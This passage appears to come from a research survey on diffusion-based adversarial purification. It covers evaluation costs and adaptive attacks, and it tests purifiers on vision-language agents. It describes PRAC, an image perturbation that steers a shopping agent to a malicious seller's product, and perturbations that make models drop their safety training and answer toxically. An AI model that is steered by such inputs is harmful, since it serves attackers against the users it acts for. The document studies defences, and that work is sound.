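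Lei and colleagues argue that the attack did not need EOT because their one-step model is deterministic. The network itself is deterministic, but the purifier adds random noise to the code before running it, and their experiments fixed the random seed. A deployed system that also fixed the seed would lose the protection of randomness. If it drew fresh noise instead, it would need to be tested with EOT.

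Another reason to expect less protection from a single step is that a one-step purifier has only the initial noise. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, most of the protection from randomness came from the noise added during denoising. A one-step purifier is also easy to differentiate, since the gradient passes through one denoising step instead of a hundred. The edge map has no useful gradient, but an attacker could apply BPDA to it.

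Few-step purifiers can restore some of the randomness. Zhang and colleagues used five denoising steps and replaced all the noise at each one. They report a robust accuracy more than 20 percentage points above that of earlier purifiers, with sampling ten times as fast. They tested only on CIFAR-10, citing limited resources. *FMVP* uses random masks for a similar purpose and reports that they help against *DiffHammer*.

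*FlowPure* includes a test with full gradients through the purifier and classifier, and presents it as a way to learn about the limits of purification. This test is especially important for *FlowPure* because its flow is deterministic, and deterministic purifiers such as DISCO have done badly once attackers had the right gradient. The evidence so far shows that one-step purifiers are much faster than slow ones, but not that they are as robust.

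### The cost of a proper test

Testing a purifier takes far more computation than using it, because the tester must purify each image at every step of the attack and pass gradients back through the purifier. On an A100, Kassis and colleagues needed about 17 seconds for one attack step on a CIFAR-10 image with ten draws, and 53 seconds with 128. Earlier code ran the draws one after another, so 128 draws would have taken about 36 minutes per step.

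An attack of 100 steps with ten draws therefore takes up to 28 minutes per image. A test on 256 images would take up to five days on one GPU, and the full CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images would take more than six months. On ImageNet, eight draws took 75 seconds per step. Kassis and colleagues used 16 draws, which at that rate would take up to 44 days for 256 photographs. The real times are shorter because an attack stops as soon as it succeeds, so the most robust defences take the longest to test.

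Researchers save computation by testing only a few hundred images (Nie and colleagues used 512), but this leaves a sampling error of several percentage points. At a robust accuracy of about 40%, showing that one purifier is two percentage points better than another would take about 4,600 images for each, if the two tests used separate samples. Many published improvements in robust accuracy are too small for their tests to detect reliably.

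Memory also restricts which attacks are practical. Lee and Kim usually could not compute gradients through several rounds of purification, so their attack used fewer rounds than the defence. Against a defence with five rounds, an attack that simulated three worked better than the alternatives they tried. Recomputing the steps instead of storing them reduces memory use but takes more time.

A fast purifier is easier to test properly. Lei and colleagues finished their evaluation of OSCP in 3 hours, while the evaluation of GDMP took 48. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws makes 4,000 forward passes through a one-step denoiser, compared with 400,000 through DiffPure. The designers of fast purifiers therefore have less excuse for testing with weak attacks, and Lei and colleagues could have run many more than ten steps.

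### Why a costly attack is not a secure defence

A tester has to attack hundreds of images to estimate robust accuracy, but an attacker may need only one to succeed. Half an hour on one GPU is little computing time for someone trying to get a single image past a filter. Kassis and colleagues also point out that attackers can prepare images in advance, so an attack doesn't have to run as fast as the system it targets. Once an image works, the attacker may be able to reuse it many times.

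In the timings above, attacking a CIFAR-10 image for 100 steps takes as long as purifying about 260 images with ten draws each. Doubling the number of denoising steps would roughly double both times and leave that ratio unchanged. In cryptography, by contrast, adding one bit to a secret key doubles the work of guessing it but hardly affects the person who holds the key. A defender who uses purification must also process every image that arrives, while the attacker processes only the images they choose.

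Attacks also get faster. Running draws in parallel made attacks with 128 draws about 41 times as fast, and attackers can substitute a three-step purifier that needs little computation for DiffPure. The computation required may still deter attackers who lack a GPU or need thousands of different images. But a robust accuracy that depends on how much computation the tester can use will fall as computing gets cheaper.

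### Paying during training instead

Bhardwaj and colleagues cite an estimate that adversarial training can take up to ten times as many network passes as ordinary training. The trained classifier then labels an image in a single pass, using the same amount of computation as an undefended one.

DiffPure is roughly estimated to need more computation than adversarial training after about 1.4 million images, or about 140,000 with a ten-draw vote. This assumes that ordinary training on CIFAR-10 goes through 50,000 images 200 times, and that each training pass takes as much computation as three classifications. Ordinary training then takes as much computation as 30 million classifications, and adversarial training adds 270 million. DiffPure took 190 times as long as the classifier on each image, so 1.4 million images would take about as much computation as adversarial training adds.

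A service that labels a million images a day would exceed either figure within two days, and would still have the lower robust accuracy that diffusion purifiers have shown on CIFAR-10. Purification makes more economic sense for an owner who checks few images or wants one purifier to protect many classifiers. It may also be the only option for a third party that runs the classifier without access to its weights or training data.

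## Do purifiers protect vision-language models and agents?

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. It can describe a photograph, read a street sign or, when it runs as an agent, use a screenshot to decide where to click. The purifiers discussed so far mostly protected classifiers, which assign one label to each photograph. An agent works with pages that contain other people's content, and an attacker may have supplied one of the images.

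Seip and Hein (2026) study such a case in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*. A shopper asks an agent to buy a T-shirt from a trusted web shop, which shows five products in a row. One seller is malicious but controls only their own product photo, which covers 6.7% of the page. The seller doesn't know where the photo will appear or which products will be beside it. A filter on the agent's actions would not flag the attack, because buying a T-shirt is what the shopper asked for.

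A purifier could clean the page before the agent reads it, but the page is much larger than the images in earlier tests. A screenshot of 960 by 540 pixels has about 1.56 million colour values, about 500 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Shrinking the screenshot to the 256 by 256 pixels of the usual ImageNet diffusion model makes everything 3.75 times narrower, so a letter eight pixels wide becomes about two pixels wide. A classifier can often recognise a dog from several parts of a picture, but an agent's decision may depend on one word or one small photo.

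### Drawing the agent's attention

Vision-language models divide an image into patches and use attention weights to set how much each patch contributes to each word of the answer. Seip and Hein's attack, PRAC, changes the seller's photo by up to 8/255 to maximise

log( attention on the seller's photo / attention on the whole page )

averaged over words, parts of the network, positions on the page and competing products. With Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, the agent chose the seller's product 93.3% of the time, compared with 19.5% when the photo was unaltered.

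JPEG compression at quality 75 lowered PRAC's success rate from 93.3% to 21.6%, close to the 20% expected by chance. But these perturbations had not been optimised to survive compression. When Seip and Hein included an approximation of JPEG in the optimisation, the success rate rose to 53.3%, and to between 32% and 45% on three other models. They did not test diffusion purifiers, which they considered unproven on screenshots and too slow for an agent that must read a new screen at every step.

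PRAC requires the weights of the target model or a closely related one. A photo optimised on three open models had almost no effect on two small commercial ones, so the threat is best established for agents built on open models.

### DiffPure-VLM and leftover noise

An attacker can also perturb a picture so that a model ignores its safety training. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models*, measured how often models gave toxic responses to 1,200 provocative text prompts. Random noise alone made toxic responses more common. For MiniGPT-4, adding noise with a standard deviation of 30/255 to a harmless picture raised the toxic share from 34.8% to 44.1%.

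An attack with a budget of 32/255 raised the toxicity rate to 59.4%, and DiffPure at t* = 0.05 lowered it to 45.5%, about the same as for plain noise. Wang and colleagues conclude that a short purification turns the perturbation into something like Gaussian noise, and point out that a histogram of the leftover changes is close to a bell curve. The similar toxicity rates are better evidence than the histogram, which ignores where each value lies in the picture. The same values could form a smooth gradient or a letter.

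Their defence, DiffPure-VLM, therefore combines the purifier with a model that tolerates noise. They fine-tuned each model's image encoder on about 6,500 instructions, adding Gaussian noise to most of the pictures. The table shows the share of toxic responses after this training.

| Model | Clean picture | Attack at 32/255 | Attack, then purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
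| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4-13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

With the purifier, toxicity returns to roughly the level for a clean picture. The attack was not designed to overcome the purifier, though. The prompts are also unrelated to the picture, so a purifier that erased the picture might have scored just as well. DiffPure-VLM also shrinks every picture to 256 by 256 pixels, and Wang and colleagues warn that this resizing may affect their results.

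### DiffCAP and the cost of reading text

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, tested whether models can still use purified pictures. Their purifier, DiffCAP, decides how much noise each picture needs:

1. Compute the picture's embedding, the list of numbers with which CLIP represents its content.
2. Add a little noise and compute the embedding again.
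3. If the cosine similarity of the last two embeddings is below 0.96, repeat step 2.
4. Otherwise, remove the noise with a diffusion model.

They found the threshold of 0.96 by adding noise to 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures until the similarities for the two groups looked alike, then averaging the clean pictures' similarities.

The table gives their results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The caption score measures how closely the model's captions match those written by people, and TextVQA is a set of questions about text in photographs.

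| Defence | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Learned JPEG | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% |

Both diffusion purifiers preserve enough of the scene for a model to caption it, but they damage text in the picture. DiffPure lowers scores on clean TextVQA pictures by 16 percentage points, and DiffCAP lowers them by nearly nine. DiffCAP does less damage because it usually stops at a lower noise level. This also makes it faster, at 1.1 seconds per picture compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

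These attacks did not account for DiffCAP. In an adaptive test at 8/255, DiffCAP kept 21.7% accuracy on TextVQA, compared with 25.1% without an attack. But that test used only 100 pictures, and its attack used BPDA with the identity function, a poor stand-in for a diffusion purifier.

Fu and colleagues also use the randomized smoothing bound of Cohen and colleagues to prove that enough noise restores the right label, but the proof requires far more noise than DiffCAP adds. For an attack that changes every value of a 224-by-224 picture by 4/255, the noise would need a standard deviation nearly five times the full range of pixel values, even if the model labelled 90% of noisy copies correctly.

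The stopping rule measures how quickly noise changes the embedding, so it may stop too early if a perturbation survives noise well.

### Purifying a page in tiles

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, from November 2026, tested diffusion purifiers on agents' inputs at full size. Its main agent uses Qwen3-VL-8B and performs TextVQA and a shopping task. In the shopping task, it must pick a named product from five cards on a simulated shop page, each with a photo, a product number, a price and a rating. Only one card is correct, so accuracy is easy to measure.

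The purifier splits the input into overlapping 256-by-256-pixel tiles, cleans each one and blends the edges. A shop page needs about 15 tiles. The main purifier is Pei and colleagues' Divide-and-Conquer, which the paper tests with its original 200 denoising steps and with only four.

The table gives the accuracy lost on unattacked inputs, in percentage points with 95% intervals. Times are for one draw on a shop page.

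| Purifier | TextVQA | Shop page | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, resized to 256 by 256 | 35.7 (29.5 to 42.0) | 16.5 (11.3 to 22.0) | 0.29 |
| 200 steps, tiles | 11.4 (7.7 to 15.3) | 3.0 (−0.5 to 6.5) | 45.57 |
| Four steps, tiles | 4.0 (0.5 to 7.6) | 3.0 (−0.3 to 6.5) | 1.05 |
| SSNI, tiles | 2.8 (0.4 to 5.5) | 2.5 (0.0 to 5.5) | 12.35 |
| DiffCAP, tiles | −0.8 (−3.1 to 1.5) | 1.0 (−1.0 to 3.0) | 0.57 |

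Resizing therefore causes most of the damage to text. On another 1,000 questions, the resized purifier lowered the score by 41.5 points, and the four-step tiled purifier lowered it by 5.9.

The loss also depends on voting. The four-step purifier's loss of 4.0 points is for a vote over 20 draws. Averaging the scores of four draws, which estimates how well a single draw does, gives a loss of 10.8 points. The 200-step purifier's 11.4 points comes from the same kind of average, so the extra steps show no visible benefit. Run one after another, 20 draws on a TextVQA photograph take about 28 seconds with four steps and 21 minutes with 200.

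On shop pages, the agent combines its scores from four draws. The draws take about four seconds with the four-step purifier and three minutes with the original 200-step one. Seip and Hein's worry about delay is therefore justified for the 200-step purifier but much less so for the four-step one. With the four-step purifier, an agent that reads 20 screens to complete a task would still spend about 84 seconds on purification.

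Tiling preserved text less well on an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The four-step purifier still lowered the model's TextVQA score by about 26.5 points when images were tiled at full size, compared with 58.8 points when they were resized.

### Perturbations that survive a web shop

Web shops often shrink and compress the photos that sellers upload, which can destroy a faint perturbation. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* therefore gives the attacker a budget of 64/255 on the photo of one wrong product. People can see such changes, but two annotators still recognised the products at least as well as in clean photos. Some of the perturbations also use EOT, which averages over random compression, resizing, noise and blur.

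A grey-box attacker tries eight perturbations on each page, and only the worst result counts. In a second test, the attacker knows the defence and optimises the perturbation through it. The table gives accuracy on 60 pages, with 95% intervals.

| Defence | Clean cost | Grey-box attacker | Attacker optimises through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% (28.3 to 51.7) | 8.3% (1.7 to 16.7) |
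| Random noise, 16/255 | 3.4 | 39.6% (28.3 to 51.3) | 12.1% (5.0 to 20.0) |
| One noise level, t* = 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% (75.0 to 93.3) | 50.8% (38.3 to 63.3) |
| Divide-and-Conquer, four steps | 3.0 | 87.5% (79.2 to 94.2) | 57.5% (45.0 to 70.0) |
| Same, with more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% (81.7 to 95.8) | 80.8% (70.8 to 90.0) |

It is important to compare defences that lose similar amounts of accuracy on clean pages, because heavier compression also gives more protection. JPEG at quality 10 kept 68.3% accuracy under attack, but lowered accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points.

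The diffusion purifier's large lead over JPEG against grey-box attackers persisted on new pages and on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On 273 new pages, the four-step purifier kept 83.2% accuracy, while the best simple transformation with a similar loss of accuracy on clean pages kept 44.0%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the corresponding accuracies against the compression-resistant perturbations were 78.3% and 28.3%.

JPEG's earlier success depended on the attack. JPEG and blur kept at least 95% accuracy against PRAC's 8/255 perturbations on these same shop pages, but about 30% against the compression-resistant ones. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested defences against transfer attacks, which an attacker prepares on other models and then uses on the target. On four open models, DiffPure lowered the average success rate of one such attack,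 M-Attack, from 60.7% to 13.8%. The paper's own attack, which is designed to change broad shapes, still succeeded 70.1% of the time after JPEG.

The simulated shop may favour diffusion purifiers because its product photos come from ImageNet, the dataset the diffusion model was trained on. A real page would contain other kinds of pictures, which the model might restore less well.

### Why the adaptive figures are upper bounds

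When the attacker optimises through the defence, JPEG gives almost no protection, while the four-step diffusion purifier keeps over half of its pages correct. The attack passes exact gradients through every denoising step, which makes it much better than the BPDA test of DiffCAP. But it runs for only 60 iterations and averages two noise draws per iteration, whereas Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 draws in their attacks on classifiers.

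Adding iterations to the attack seems to matter more than adding draws. A longer attack lowered the accuracy of the purifier with a single noise level by another 15 points. At the end of that attack, using eight draws instead of two left that purifier's accuracy unchanged and lowered Divide-and-Conquer's by 2.5 points.

On ten pages, raising the perturbation budget did not help the attacker at first, although it should. Accuracy with the four-step Divide-and-Conquer was 70% at 8/255 and 75% at 24/255. It was 30% at 128/255, which is still high. The attack is meant to make the agent choose a particular wrong product, so complete success would leave accuracy at 0%, not the 20% expected by chance.

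The 80.8% for the version with more noise is the least certain figure, because the paper does not report these checks for it. The extra noise may protect the agent, or it may only make the gradient harder to estimate from two draws. The intervals in the table cover only the uncertainty from which 60 pages were chosen, not the possibility that the attack was weak.

In one way, the test is harder for the defence than a real shop would be, because the attacker optimises on the exact page that the agent will see. The seller in Seip and Hein's work doesn't know where the photo will appear or what it will compete with.

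### The overall noise level does the work

Divide-and-Conquer uses a mask to choose where to add more noise, and SSNI estimates how much noise each image needs. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* finds that neither helps on shop pages when the clean cost is the same. Purifying the whole page at one fixed level shows how strongly that level affects the result against grey-box attackers:

| Noise level t* | Clean cost | Accuracy under attack |
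|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.4 | 27.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 51.7% |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 85.0% |
| 0.3 | 7.0 | 88.3% |
| 0.4 | 15.5 | 81.7% |

Removing the mask from the four-step Divide-and-Conquer lowered its accuracy from 87.5% to 84.2%, which is well within sampling error. On the 273 new pages, the difference was 1.6 points (−0.7 to 4.0).

SSNI kept 56.7% accuracy, while a fixed noise level of 0.175, which reduces accuracy on clean images by the same amount, kept 75.0%. SSNI relies on attacked images having a larger score norm than clean ones, but its estimator treats smooth perturbations as ordinary picture content. On the tiles covering the attacked photo, they raised the estimated noise level by only about 1%, from 0.0785 to 0.0793.

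DiffCAP's stopping rule did worse, adding very little protection. With five versions of it, the agent's accuracy was between 28.3% and 35.0%. Without a defence, the same perturbations made the agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of the 60 pages, so its accuracy was at most 28.3%.

These estimates work better against faint perturbations. With a budget of 8/255 on TextVQA, the undefended model kept 22.8% accuracy, DiffCAP kept 60.6%, SSNI kept 84.7% and the four-step Divide-and-Conquer kept 87.6%.

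The evidence against the mask comes from grey-box attacks. When attackers optimised through the defence, Divide-and-Conquer did somewhat better than a purifier with a fixed level of 0.2. The mask's effect in that setting is unknown, because the two purifiers use different numbers of steps and the paper reports no adaptive result for Divide-and-Conquer without its mask.

### Damage and protection fall on the same place

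Limiting the damage to the unimportant parts of a page would not solve the problem, because the agent needs to see the same part that the attacker needs to change. When the testers blanked out the photo of the requested product, the undefended agent's accuracy fell to 21.0%, about chance. Blanking out another product's photo left its accuracy at 93.5%.

The same was true of text. Attacks that changed only the strokes of letters succeeded on 64% of 50 TextVQA images, although the strokes cover a small area. Attacks on areas of the same size without text succeeded on 5% of 21 images. The text attack was run for longer, but with equal effort it still succeeded on 50%.

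Purifying only the product photos reduced clean accuracy 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole shop page (0.95 to 1.16), while purifying everything except the photos reduced it by only 0.8 points. On TextVQA, nearly all the loss came from purifying the tiles containing text.

If the purifier were given the photos' locations, it could save computation by purifying only the photos. Each photo fits in one tile, so it would process five tiles instead of about 15. The agent would still lose about as much accuracy on clean pages.
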